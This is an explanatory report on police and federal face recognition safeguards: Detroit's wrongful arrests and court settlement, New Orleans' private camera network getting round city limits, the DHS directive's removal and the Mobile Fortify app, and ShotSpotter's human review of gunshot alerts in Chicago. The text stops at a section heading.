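A lineup is useful evidence when police suspect someone for reasons other than appearance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that witnesses pick the real offender 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 5% of the time. A pick is then 12 times as likely if the suspect is guilty. But if software chose an innocent suspect for looking like the offender, witnesses might pick that person 40% of the time. A pick would then be only one and a half times as likely if the suspect is guilty, but the form in the case file would look the same. Phil Mayor, an ACLU lawyer, told Michigan Public that police had "used a computer to create a rigged lineup". Using a different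 photograph does not solve the problem, because the suspect still looks like the offender. Woodruff's lineup used an eight-year-old mug shot, not the picture the search had found.

This is also why the "lead only" warning did not work. Under the warning, detectives needed more than a match, and they could meet that requirement with a lineup even though the lineup was not independent of the match.

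The department's leaders mostly blamed individuals. James Craig, the chief when police arrested Williams, called the investigation "sloppy", and his successor, James White, blamed "very poor" police work in Woodruff's case, Insurance Journal (2023) reported. They were partly right, since a few phone calls could have cleared Williams. But different detectives made the same mistake three years apart, which suggests the procedure was also at fault.

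White tightened the procedure in August 2023. Under the revised policy, *Facial Recognition* (2023), detectives had to establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, by methods other than face recognition, and two commanders had to approve any arrest or warrant request that followed a match. However, the policy listed "eyewitness testimony" among the acceptable methods, so a detective could still rely on a lineup.

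Woodruff sued, but in August 2025 Levy dismissed the case because Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the detective lacked probable cause, though Levy found the arrest "troubling for many reasons" (Michigan Public, 2025). The lawyer planned to appeal. If the ruling stands, the constitutional rule against unreasonable arrests protects people less than the department's own promises do, and someone in Woodruff's position would need another way to enforce those promises.

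### The settlement of June 2024

Williams's lawsuit produced a face recognition policy that a court can enforce. Judge Laurie Michelson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan entered the settlement on 28 June 2024 in the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024). The city paid Williams $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. Oliver's case ended two months later with a payment of $110,000. Williams's settlement also binds the department to new rules on face searches and lineups, which the board had approved in May.

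The most important rule is that, before a lineup, a supervisor must make sure that reliable evidence independent of the face match links the suspect to the crime. Only people who saw the offender in person may view a lineup, which would have excluded the consultant in Williams's case. An officer who does not know which person is the suspect must show the photographs one at a time, and they may not include the picture the software found. Nobody may tell the witness about the match. Witnesses must record how confident they are, and police must film the procedure if possible.

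A second rule closes a gap in the 2023 policy by barring police from arresting anyone, or asking for a warrant, based only on a match and a lineup identification. Police also need additional evidence that is independent and reliable, and the approval of two commanders, a requirement introduced in 2023.

The disclosure rules give people outside the department a way to find mistakes. Detectives must attach the report of a match to any warrant request that names the person matched. If police used face recognition at any stage of a case and prosecutors charge someone, the department must give the prosecutors its forms on the search. The forms must show the original image and any edits, and identify features that make the result less reliable, such as poor light. They must also state how many other photographs of the matched person the database holds, and when each was taken. In Williams's case,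 these details would have shown the magistrate that the software had matched an expired licence photograph, not his current one.

The settlement requires the department to tell the prosecutor about a search, and the information then "may be available" to the defence through the normal exchange of evidence, according to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement*. These terms are weaker than Michigan Public reported, which was that police and prosecutors must tell defence lawyers about a search.

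All sworn officers must take yearly training on both policies. Detectives in precinct units that use face recognition must also learn how a search works, why a poor image makes it less reliable, and that studies have found the technology less accurate for people with darker skin.

The agreement also forbids the department from weakening these protections for four years, and any proposed change must go to the ACLU of Michigan. Either side can ask the judge to enforce the terms, and the judge can order compliance and award legal costs. This makes the promise binding in a way that the 2019 policy was not. But only Williams, the city and its police officials are parties, so someone wrongly arrested in 2027 could not ask the judge to enforce the agreement and would have to sue separately or persuade Williams's lawyers to act.

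### The audit of old cases

The department's Civil Rights Division also had 180 days to identify every case from February 2017 to 10 August 2023 in which a face recognition match preceded an arrest or a warrant. For each case, the auditors had to record whether police had held a lineup and what independent evidence they had. If the auditors found no independent evidence, the department had to notify the prosecutor.

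People who never fought their cases have the most to gain. Mayor told ABC News that defendants with a face recognition match and a lineup identification against them often come under "significant pressure to plead guilty". Convictions from those pleas would not appear in any list of dismissed charges.

The audit was due in late December 2024. In April 2026 a police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that it was complete but could not immediately provide a summary of its findings. The settlement does not require the department to publish them, and the auditors work for the department. The public therefore does not know how many arrests, if any, were unsupported. The department also told BridgeDetroit that it had no data on how often face recognition had led to an arrest or conviction, even though the auditors had to compile a list of such arrests.

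### Why searches fell

The number of searches has dropped sharply. The figures below come from BridgeDetroit; Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*; the department's presentation to the board, *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025); and the department's weekly reports from the end of December 2025 and from April 2026. Where two numbers appear, the sources differ slightly.

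| Period | Searches | Leads produced |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | about 69 |
| 2021 | 136 | no figure |
| 2023 | 100 or 102 | 40 |
| 2024 | 27 or 28 | 15 |
| 2025 | 9 | 1 |
| 2026, to 5 April | 1 | 1 |

The 2025 total is 91% below the 2023 total, and the decline must have started before the judge entered the settlement at the end of June 2024. At the 2023 rate, police would have run about 50 searches by then, but they ran at most 28 in the whole year. The 2023 requirement for two commanders' approval and the publicity about Woodruff are likely causes. Officers may also have anticipated the new rules, which the department had been negotiating for a year and a half. The department attributes the decline to the policy changes that followed the settlement, and Ramis Wadood of the ACLU agrees that the stricter rules are having their intended effect. Those changes cannot explain the start of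 the decline, but they may explain the further fall in 2025.

Another possible cause is the end of the city's own software contract. The department says it spent about $2.4 million on face recognition and has spent nothing since 2022. But it still ran about 100 searches in 2023, so losing the contract did not stop the searches. The department could use the state's system instead, and the 2023 policy already described officers using the software through a state network.

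Detroit's count of searches may be incomplete because the Michigan State Police also run searches for the department under an agreement. The department says its reports to the board include these searches. BridgeDetroit asked the state police for their own figures on Detroit's requests from 2020 to 2026. The state police first quoted a price of $1,000, and in April 2026 the site was still waiting for an answer to a narrower request. Comparing the two sets of records would be the best available test of the decline.

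Even that test would miss searches that officers ran informally, through another agency or an unapproved app. Detroit police arrested and released a woman named Crutchfield in 2024. She has sued, alleging another face recognition error, but police told Michigan Public (2025) that they had not used the software in her case. No public evidence shows that hidden searches account for much of the decline, and an officer who ran one would risk losing their job. The weekly reports show no violations in 2025 or early 2026, but they include only what the department knows about and chooses to record.

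Fewer searches also do not prove that police follow the rules when they do search. If commanders and examiners were filtering out weak requests, a larger share of searches should produce leads. That share rose from 39% in 2023 to 56% in 2024, then fell to one in nine in 2025, when there were too few searches to show a trend.

### After June 2028

The judge's power to enforce the settlement ends on 28 June 2028, as do the ban on weakening the rules and the duty to train officers. The policies will remain in the police manual, but the department can then propose looser ones without sending them to the ACLU first.

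It will still need the approval of the Board of Police Commissioners. One current member, Victoria Camille, told BridgeDetroit that face recognition should be a "last resort", but a future board may disagree. The city's promise to implement the new policies has no end date of its own, so Williams could perhaps sue for breach of contract if the department dropped them. But he would have to start a new case, and a court might decide that the promise had expired with the rest of the agreement.

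## New Orleans: a city limit on face surveillance and a private camera network

New Orleans put its limits on police face recognition in city law, so its police, unlike New York's, could not change the rules on their own. But for about two years a private camera network matched the faces of people on the street and sent the results to officers' phones. None of the arrests this led to appeared in the reports the law required.

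### From a ban to a limited permission

The City Council banned face recognition in December 2020, by six votes to one. A month earlier The Lens, a local news site, had revealed that the police were using it, despite years of denials. The city explained that it did not own the software. Detectives had been sending requests to the Louisiana State Police under a formal arrangement dating from at least 2018, according to The Lens' *City releases dozens of pages of emails*.

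The ban therefore covered access as well as ownership. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* reported an exception for face recognition evidence that the city had not generated, requested or known about.

In July 2022, with killings at levels last seen in the mid-2000s, the council voted 4–2 to let police use facial recognition to investigate 39 listed crimes, Insurance Journal reported. The sponsors of a second ordinance, passed in August, wanted a judge or magistrate commissioner to approve each request, but the council dropped the idea after the criminal court's judges objected that they did not know enough about the technology. Police still had to send a council committee quarterly reports on their requests, including whether an arrest followed, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition*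 (2022).

The New Orleans Police Department's *Use of Facial Recognition for Criminal Investigations* (2022), the part of the police manual that turned these rules into a procedure, took effect that October. A detective who has a still image of a suspect in a violent crime fills in a form and swears that other reasonable ways to identify the person have failed. If a supervisor approves, the image goes to a state centre, where examiners return a match only if at least two of them agree. A match alone does not justify a stop, an arrest or a warrant. The detective reports within 30 days whether the match helped. Under the manual, police also "shall not use facial recognition technology as a surveillance tool".

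### How the camera network worked

Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded the nonprofit Project NOLA in 2009. Businesses, churches and residents host its roughly 5,000 cameras in the city, and the cameras send video to a control room on the University of New Orleans campus. The city does not pay the group or have a contract with it. After a local woman left the group $87,000, Lagarde began buying cameras that can match faces from about 700 feet away. By 2025 there were more than 200 of them, mainly in the French Quarter and nearby commercial districts.

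The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) described how police used the cameras. Lagarde had built a database of names and faces, partly from mug shots. Project NOLA said it held more than 30,000 people in 2023. The group also decided whom the cameras should actively look for, and this watchlist had about 250 people by December 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*. When the software found a likely match, it sent the person's name and location to an app that individual officers had installed on their phones. The officers quickly researched the person, went to the location and tried to make an arrest.

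Officers could not search the system or edit the watchlist themselves, but they could ask Lagarde for help. In 2024 a detective investigating a phone snatching sent him stills of the suspect. Lagarde found better pictures by searching for the man's clothing, then used face recognition to get a possible name. The detective found social media photographs of a man with the same tattoos and obtained a warrant. Lagarde put the man on the watchlist, and a few days later the cameras detected him and alerted police, who arrested him. He pleaded guilty to theft.

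The tattoos were stronger corroboration than the lineups in Detroit, but the police report left out both uses of face recognition. David Barnes, who oversees the department's legal research, told the Post that the detective had asked only for video and that Lagarde sometimes overstates his technology's role.

The network bypassed most of the conditions set in 2022:

| Condition | What happened with Project NOLA |
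|---|---|
| A still image of a suspect in a violent crime | Cameras scanned everyone who passed, and at least four of the people arrested faced only nonviolent charges |
| A supervisor's approval for each request | Officers received alerts without making a request |
| Agreement between two trained examiners | The software sent its matches straight to officers' phones |
| No arrest on a match alone | Police say officers always look for probable cause, but most arrest reports left out the match, so outsiders cannot easily check |
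| Regular reports to the council | None of the arrests appeared in them |
| No use as a surveillance tool | Cameras watched the streets continuously for people on the list |

The lack of examiners matters more in live scanning than in an ordinary search. If, to use invented numbers, the cameras scanned 100,000 faces a day and the software wrongly matched one in 10,000, it would send ten false alerts a day, and officers would have only minutes to notice each mistake. Lagarde says there are hundreds of hits on busy days. Nobody has published a full list of the arrests, so the real number of errors is unknown.

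### Why the council's reports missed it

According to official figures, the police rarely used face recognition. Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023) reported that matches led to no arrests in the first nine months. Monitors counted 19 requests to the state centre in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA facial recognition back on table for New Orleans police*, and by May 2025 the approved procedure had helped in only one case that led to an arrest. Project NOLA claimed on Facebook that its face recognition cameras had played a role in at least 34 arrests since early 2023.

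The official figures left out the matches that officers were getting from Project NOLA. Investigators had complained that the approved procedure took too long and often found nothing, which gave them a reason to look for matches elsewhere. Opponents of the technology drew the wrong conclusion from these incomplete figures. Eye on Surveillance, a local coalition that had campaigned for the ban, told Verite News that the figures confirmed its view that mass camera systems are ineffective. Council Member JP Morrell called the police's use of face recognition "wholly ineffective", in remarks quoted by the National Criminal Justice Association.

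The gap arose because the department based its count on request forms, and unrequested alerts did not generate a form. Detectives who asked Lagarde for a face search should have filled one in, because the manual requires every request for access to face recognition to go through the department's intelligence unit. But the council had no other records to check the forms against. Project NOLA had its own records, but many public records rules do not cover it because it is a private body.

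Matthew Wollenweber, a security engineer, tried to make the comparison himself. He collected Project NOLA's public posts about face matches it had passed to police, then asked the police for their records of the same events. He wrote in an opinion article in The Lens, *NOPD is using images of you from more than 5,000 cameras* (2025), that the department said it had none. Council members could have read the same posts, so the network was never completely secret.

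### The suspension and the claim that a match is only a tip

The Washington Post began asking for records about the alerts in February 2025. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, said that one of her captains then found a possible problem during a review. On 8 April she told Project NOLA to turn off the alerts to her officers until she was sure they were lawful. The Post published its investigation in May. Kirkpatrick promised a formal review of how many officers had used the alerts, how many arrests had followed and how often the matches had been wrong.

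During the suspension, the alerts still went to Project NOLA's staff, who passed the locations of wanted people to the police by phone, text and email.

Some officials argued that police had broken no rule because they were only receiving tips. Jason Williams, the district attorney, who had helped draft the 2020 ban as a council member, told the Post that a call from Lagarde about a crime was no different from a call from a neighbour looking out of her window. The argument had some basis in the earlier law. According to Governing, Council Member Eugene Green said in 2022 that investigators could use information "dropped into their lap" even under the ban.

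However, the ban's exception did not cover evidence that the city had requested or knew about. Officers who installed the app knew what it was for, and detectives sent Lagarde pictures of people they wanted him to find. This workaround went further than the New York fire marshal's search because it was an ongoing service. Officers who asked for face matches probably also broke the rules directly.

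### The failed amendment

Kirkpatrick asked the council to change the law. Barnes drafted an ordinance, and Green and another council member, Oliver Thomas, sponsored it. Under the draft, police could have used live matching to find missing people and to investigate 49 actual or attempted crimes, from murder to purse snatching, according to French (2025), in *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech*. The draft barred the use of live matching for immigration enforcement.

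It would also have revealed some of the hidden activity. Police would have had to report on the software and its accuracy, and Project NOLA would have needed a formal data-sharing agreement to resume its alerts, Barnes said in The Washington Post's *New Orleans pushes to legalize police use of 'facial surveillance'* (2025).

An undated draft of the New Orleans Police Department's new policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, also weakens some safeguards and adds others. It drops the ban on surveillance and says only that other examiners "should" review a match. But it requires officers to log requests to any outside entity and, like Detroit's settlement, forbids arrests based only on a match and a lineup.

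The council postponed its vote several times. Thomas, who was running for mayor, withdrew the ordinance in August 2025, and his campaign said it needed more study, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*. One concern was a new state law, Act 399, which makes it a felony for local officials to refuse formal requests for cooperation from federal immigration agencies. Morrell had said he would vote no because officers could not obey both that law and the draft's ban on using facial recognition for immigration enforcement.

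### The arguments over live matching

The jail escape of 16 May 2025 gave supporters their best example. Ten men broke out, and the state police sent Project NOLA the men's details at 10:35 that morning. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* reports that within ten minutes the cameras had found two of them in the French Quarter, which led to one arrest. Kirkpatrick called this "the exact reason" the technology was critical. Her own officers had already stopped receiving the alerts, but state police and federal agencies still got them.

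Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* reported that Kirkpatrick also cited the Bourbon Street attack of 1 January 2025, which killed 14 people, when she made her case to a council committee. The attack is weaker support for her case because a watchlist can help police find a known fugitive but cannot warn them about someone who is not on it. An independent report commissioned after the attack found the department understaffed and suggested that it explore several new tools, but did not recommend face recognition.

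Lagarde says his network has its own safeguards. He asks police for a case number with each face search, and the people who host his cameras can unplug them if he abuses their trust. People on the watchlist have no comparable power. The city's chief public defender told The Washington Post that Project NOLA has no duty to give defendants information about a match. Wollenweber says that the group has no set process for adding people to the watchlist, and that staff have added associates of suspected gang members after finding them on social media.

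Kirkpatrick thinks a private body should not hold these controls and wants the city to run its own system. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana replied that a city system could fall into the hands of state or federal agencies, whatever a local ordinance said. Lagarde says he would refuse searches for immigration enforcement, but the ACLU thinks federal agents could subpoena his data.

Green challenged critics to name a case of abuse. Such cases would be hard to find, because a person whose arrest report does not mention face recognition has little reason to suspect it was used.

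### The reopening and the position in late 2026

Project NOLA cut off the department's remote access to its cameras in September 2025 because footage of a homicide had reached a television production company. The nonprofit restored live viewing and playback after Kirkpatrick met its leaders on 4 November. The face alerts stayed off, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*, published in December. No public penalty had followed from the face alerts.

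Lagarde and his staff continued to help the police in other ways. He said in December that his staff still sent the police "unsolicited" tips when the cameras found someone they wanted. Stanley (2026), an ACLU analyst, writes in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* that emails obtained by Wollenweber show officers were also still sending Lagarde photographs in November to locate suspects. Stanley infers that this continued into 2026, but Wollenweber has received no later records.

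Wollenweber filed a complaint against the officers. The department dismissed it, reasoning that sending the photographs was not a "use" of face recognition. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the department's manual, which covers requests for access as well as use.

The 2022 ordinance appears to remain in force in late 2026. The city does not appear to have legalised live alerts to its police, and there is no public evidence that the alerts have resumed. Project NOLA was still advertising face recognition in August 2026, according to Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*. Helena Moreno, who co-sponsored the August 2022 safeguards, is now mayor. Her administration decided in August 2026 not to apply for a federal policing technology grant that required help with deportations, according to Ludwig (2026), *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech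 Police. New Orleans Just Said “No”*. That decision does not affect Project NOLA, which does not need city money.

Also in August, the council unanimously required quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). Flights by the department's own drones should be easier to count than alerts from private cameras.

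## US Homeland Security: a face recognition directive that disappeared

In September 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security adopted Directive 026-11, an internal order that limited how its agencies could use face recognition. The directive disappeared from the department's website in February 2025, and by June immigration officers were scanning faces in the street with a new phone app. A spokesperson said policy had not changed, but oversight staff who asked whether the directive still applied got no answer.

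### What the directive required

The directive covered the whole department, including Customs and Border Protection (CBP); Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people; and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers.

The directive barred staff from using face recognition to target people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or for "systemic, indiscriminate, or wide-scale monitoring", according to HSToday. Staff also could not treat a match as the sole basis for law enforcement or for civil enforcement, which includes deportation. Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy* reports that an examiner had to check a possible match by hand before anyone acted on it. US citizens could decline face recognition in some settings outside law enforcement, such as identity checks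 at airports.

The department also promised to test its systems for accuracy and bias, and to review each use centrally before it began. Its chief information officer and the head of the agency concerned both had to approve the use. In an emergency, an agency could ask for a provisional 30-day approval, but it had to notify the privacy and civil rights offices and start the normal compliance work within that time.

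The department carried out some of the directive's requirements. In January 2025 it published a required report with performance reviews of eight priority uses, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*. But EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA's Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* noted in May 2025 that the department's chief privacy officer had not done a required review of TSA's face recognition.

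The department's leaders could end this internal order without a vote or public notice, and no court settlement required them to keep it. By contrast, New Orleans police needed the city council to relax their rules, and a court settlement bars Detroit's police from weakening theirs until 2028.

### Withdrawn, or only taken off the website?

Accounts differ on when the directive was removed. WIRED put it about three weeks after President Trump's inauguration, which would be around 10 February 2025. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*, the directive was still online on 14 February and disappeared shortly afterwards. The department's page for it is now labelled "archived content".

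It is less clear whether the department rescinded the directive or only stopped publishing it. In a lawsuit described below, Illinois and Chicago allege that the department rescinded it on or before 14 February, which could be true even if the page stayed up a little longer. A department spokesperson called the removal routine website maintenance and said that such changes "do not represent a change in policy", according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*.

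The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog for security programmes, was well placed to settle the question because its staff had been investigating TSA's face recognition for seven years. But in January 2025, Trump fired the board's three Democratic members, leaving one active member, too few for a formal vote. That member, Beth Williams, released the findings as a staff report in May, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*.

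The staff found that the directive was no longer on the website. The department did not tell them whether the directive still bound its agencies or would be replaced. The staff recommended that the department restore the directive and publicly confirm that it was in force, or issue an equivalent.

If the department rescinded the directive, it withdrew the promise, and its spokesperson's statement was misleading. If the directive is still in force, ICE has to follow it, and some of what officials have said about the new app is hard to reconcile with the directive's rules.

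### How a street scan works

The public learned of the app, Mobile Fortify, on 26 June 2025, when the news site 404 Media reported on leaked emails. In one, ICE told its enforcement and removal staff to use the app on people whose identity they did not know.

The Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarises how the app works, based on an internal privacy document. An officer photographs a person's face with a phone, and the app sends the picture to the Traveler Verification Service, which CBP built to check travellers' identities. If that finds no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints, and the app compares them with the government's largest biometric database. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that a successful search returns biographical details and shows whether the person has been ordered to leave the country.

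The app also links records from the State Department, CBP, the FBI and the states, according to user manuals cited in 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*. The underlying databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), though a single scan may not search all of them.

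The larger the collection of photographs searched, the less an officer should trust a match. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in 100 million (an invented rate). A search of 200 million photographs would then produce two false matches on average, and a search of 1.2 billion would produce 12. A poorly lit street photograph makes errors even more likely.

Illinois and Chicago describe one such stop in their complaint. Masked agents stopped two teenagers riding bicycles near a high school and demanded proof of citizenship. One said he was 16 and a citizen, but he did not have his school identity card with him. An agent asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?", and the colleague pointed a phone at the boy's face.

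According to the complaint, officers had used the app more than 100,000 times since its launch around June 2025. That is roughly 13,000 uses a month up to January 2026, when the two governments sued. WIRED gave the same total in February but may have taken it from the complaint. These figures don't show how many different people officers scanned or how often the app was wrong.

### How the app was approved

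Before a federal agency collects personal data in a new way, its privacy staff fill in a short form, the privacy threshold analysis, to decide whether they need a full privacy impact assessment. The form for Mobile Fortify indicated that they needed one. But privacy officers at ICE and CBP decided that "existing privacy documentation is sufficient", according to a letter to the department from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) and 24 other organisations.

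One of the older assessments that Homeland Security relied on dealt with people under investigation or subject to removal. Officers can use Mobile Fortify to scan anyone they meet, so that assessment does not cover the risk to passers-by. EPIC argues that the app needed its own assessment.

The form's date is also in dispute. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists it under 1 February 2025, when the directive was still online, while EPIC dates it to 12 May. The May date fits better with WIRED's account, in which the department approved the app after dismantling its central privacy reviews and removing the department-wide limits on face recognition.

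ICE stated on the form that it gives people no opportunity to decline a scan. It keeps photographs and fingerprints for 15 years, including photographs that match nobody. It acknowledged on the form that some photographs will be of US citizens, because officers do not know someone's citizenship when they first meet them.

### The app compared with the directive

| Rule in the directive | Practice with Mobile Fortify | Conflict? |
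|---|---|---|
| No wide-scale or indiscriminate monitoring | Officers may scan anyone they encounter, and that person's associates | Yes, if officers scan people without a specific reason |
| No targeting of people solely for exercising constitutional rights | People who observed immigration operations allege that officers recorded them and that they were penalised | Yes, if the allegations are true |
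| A match is never the sole basis for enforcement | ICE officials reportedly treat a match as "definitive" | Yes, if officers act without other evidence |
| An examiner checks a possible match by hand | The result goes to the phone of the officer making the stop | Apparently |
| Citizens may decline some uses outside law enforcement | Nobody may decline | No, because a street stop is law enforcement |
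| Testing for accuracy and bias | The department has not published performance figures for the app | Unknown |
| The chief information officer approves each use | Privacy officers at ICE and CBP accepted older paperwork | Unknown |

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE officials had told him that a match is a "definitive determination" of a person's status, and that an officer may prefer it to a birth certificate. If so, ICE trusts the app more than CBP, the agency that developed it, does. EPIC notes that CBP checks other sources, such as passports, when there is a problem with a face match at the border.

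A CBP official's testimony shows why that check matters. Officers used the app twice on a woman they had detained during a raid, and it returned two different names, both incorrect, according to 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. The error was apparent because the names differed. An officer who had scanned her only once would have seen one wrong name and no sign of a mistake.

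Restoring the directive would not end some of the practices that critics object to most. It gave people no right to refuse a scan during enforcement. It prohibited collecting a face image solely because of characteristics such as age, but did not set a higher threshold for scanning children or a shorter retention period for their pictures, as Biometric Update points out.

### The federal rules that remained

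Homeland Security still had duties under a White House rule, memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memorandum deals with "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people.

Agencies that use such a system must test it before deployment, assess its likely effects and monitor its performance. They must also train its operators, ensure that a human can intervene, give affected people a way to appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public. The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt these practices and required them to stop using systems that did not comply, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. Unlike the directive, the memorandum does not ban wide-scale monitoring or enforcement action based solely on a face recognition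 match.

Agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI systems. Homeland Security's 2025 inventory revealed that the app's vendor was the Japanese company NEC, according to Kris Yotam's wiki, which has a copy of the Wikipedia article *Mobile Fortify*. ICE and CBP both listed the app as high-impact and already deployed. CBP reported that it had sufficient monitoring in place, but ICE was still developing its monitoring and had not finished its impact assessment.

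ICE had therefore put the app into use before completing one of the main safeguards. The inventory came out in late January 2026, a little over two months before the deadline, so it cannot show whether ICE met it. The memorandum is also easier to change than a statute, and it had itself replaced a memorandum that the Biden administration issued a year earlier.

### The department's defence and the challenges to it

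The department told 404 Media that it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". It gave a fuller justification in its privacy form, where it said the app exists to identify people who can lawfully be deported. An officer needs to know who someone is, and a correct match could end a mistaken stop sooner. Those are reasons to use a match to guide further questions, but they don't explain why a match should outweigh a birth certificate.

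Nine Democratic senators wrote to ICE's acting director in September 2025, asking him to stop using the app and explain the policies governing it. They wrote again in November after receiving no reply, according to Kris Yotam's wiki. As members of the minority party, they could not issue subpoenas on their own.

Courts can compel disclosure, and several lawsuits are challenging the department's conduct. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* reported that Minnesota sued at about the same time as Illinois and Chicago. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, an opinion article by Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), states that agents had used Mobile Fortify throughout a large operation in Minnesota. The city of Minneapolis estimates that the operation led to 4,000 arrests.

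People who watched immigration officers at work have brought their own cases. In July 2026 three of them alleged that the department had illegally recorded them and then revoked their membership of its trusted traveller programmes, which speed up border checks, according to Raw Story's *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces* (2026). That October, Kimery (2026) reported in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* that court records from a case brought by observers in Maine show how ICE's records on a person can feed into CBP's border screening. A scan in the street could therefore affect a person's border screening long after the officer lets them go.

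These suits challenge much more than the missing directive. An internal order usually gives the public no right to sue, so to win, the plaintiffs must rely on a statute or the Constitution. The directive can still help them as evidence that the department once considered these limits necessary.

### Extending the app to local police

Under the original privacy form, only ICE staff and some CBP officers helping with deportations could use Mobile Fortify. The department has since given similar tools to local police who enforce immigration law under agreements with ICE. In November 2025, 404 Media reported on one called Mobile Identify. After a scan, the officer gets an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go.

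An instruction like that leaves little room for human review because the officer cannot see how close the match was or weigh it against other information. Mueller and colleagues found that people were more willing to accept a match when they were given only a verdict like this.

The public learned of a larger expansion in June 2026. According to an internal document obtained by Cox, ICE planned to give face recognition to potentially more than 1,000 local agencies. Two weeks later Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, reported that some of these agencies already had it. The privacy form for the tool, called the ICE Task Force Module, gives a launch date of 24 September 2025, more than eight months before the plan became public. Cox described the tool as a second app, but Biometric Update thought it was probably Mobile Fortify under another name.

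Nate Wessler of the ACLU told Cox that the department's "embarrassingly cursory" document failed to address the harm that false matches would do when used by officers untrained in immigration law. The department has given local police more cautious advice in voluntary best practices it wrote with the Department of Justice, under which a face match is only an investigative lead and never the sole basis for identifying someone. It remains unclear whether anyone outside the department could audit local officers' scans or how a person could challenge a wrong match.

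## Chicago: human reviewers and accuracy claims in gunshot detection

Mobile Fortify sends its results straight to the officer who made the scan. With ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunfire by sound, an employee of the company that sells it listens to a suspected gunshot before police get an alert. Chicago used ShotSpotter in 12 of its 22 police districts until September 2024. The company, now called SoundThinking, advertised a high accuracy rate and guaranteed the city a minimum level of detection, but it kept most information about its reviewers secret.

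### How a noise becomes an alert

SoundThinking fixes microphones to light poles and similar structures, usually 15 to 20 per square mile, according to *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (Max, 2023). Max heads the forensic science division of the public defender's office in Cook County, which includes Chicago. When at least three microphones pick up a loud, sudden noise, the system sends a short recording to a review centre, where a reviewer listens to it and looks at the sound wave, according to the City of San Francisco (2021). The reviewer can change the software's classification from gunshot to non-gunshot, or the reverse. The company aims to finish the whole process within 60 seconds of the noise.

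The software locates a noise by comparing when it reached different microphones. Sound travels about 340 metres a second. Suppose microphones A and B are 680 metres apart on a street that runs east to west, and A picks up a bang one second before B. The source must be 340 metres closer to A than to B. A shot on the street between them, 170 metres from A and 510 metres from B, would fit. So would a shot 510 metres due north of A, which is 850 metres from B.

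A third microphone, C, can distinguish between the two shots. If C is 1,020 metres north of A, the sound of the northern shot would reach A and C at the same time, while the sound of the shot on the street would reach C about two and a half seconds after it reached A.

Buildings complicate this by blocking and reflecting sound. If an indirect route delayed the sound's arrival at B by a tenth of a second, the estimated position of the shot on the street would move by 17 metres. The company promises in its contracts a location within 25 metres.

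Telling gunfire from other noises is even harder, because firecrackers, nail guns and backfiring cars also make short, sharp sounds. Until 2011, the company relied on its customers' dispatchers and police to review possible gunshots. It then hired its own reviewers, so the company whose accuracy was in question was also doing the checking.

### Four different promises

| Promise | Form | What outsiders could check |
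|---|---|---|
| Trained people review suspected gunshots | Company statements | Very little, because the company treated its training material as a trade secret |
| The system is 97% accurate | Company and police statements | A summary figure that depended on customers' error reports |
| The system detects at least 90% of outdoor gunfire, except from silenced or very small-calibre guns | Contract with the city | Police records of known shootings |
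| The sensors do not keep recordings of ordinary speech | Company policy | One outside review, in 2019 |

The contractual promise looks the most binding, because SoundThinking said in a reply to critics that it faced "financial penalties" if it fell below 90%. The guarantee covers only missed gunfire. A system that sent an alert for every loud noise would miss almost nothing, so a city also needs to know how many alerts are false.

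### What the reviewers' guide says

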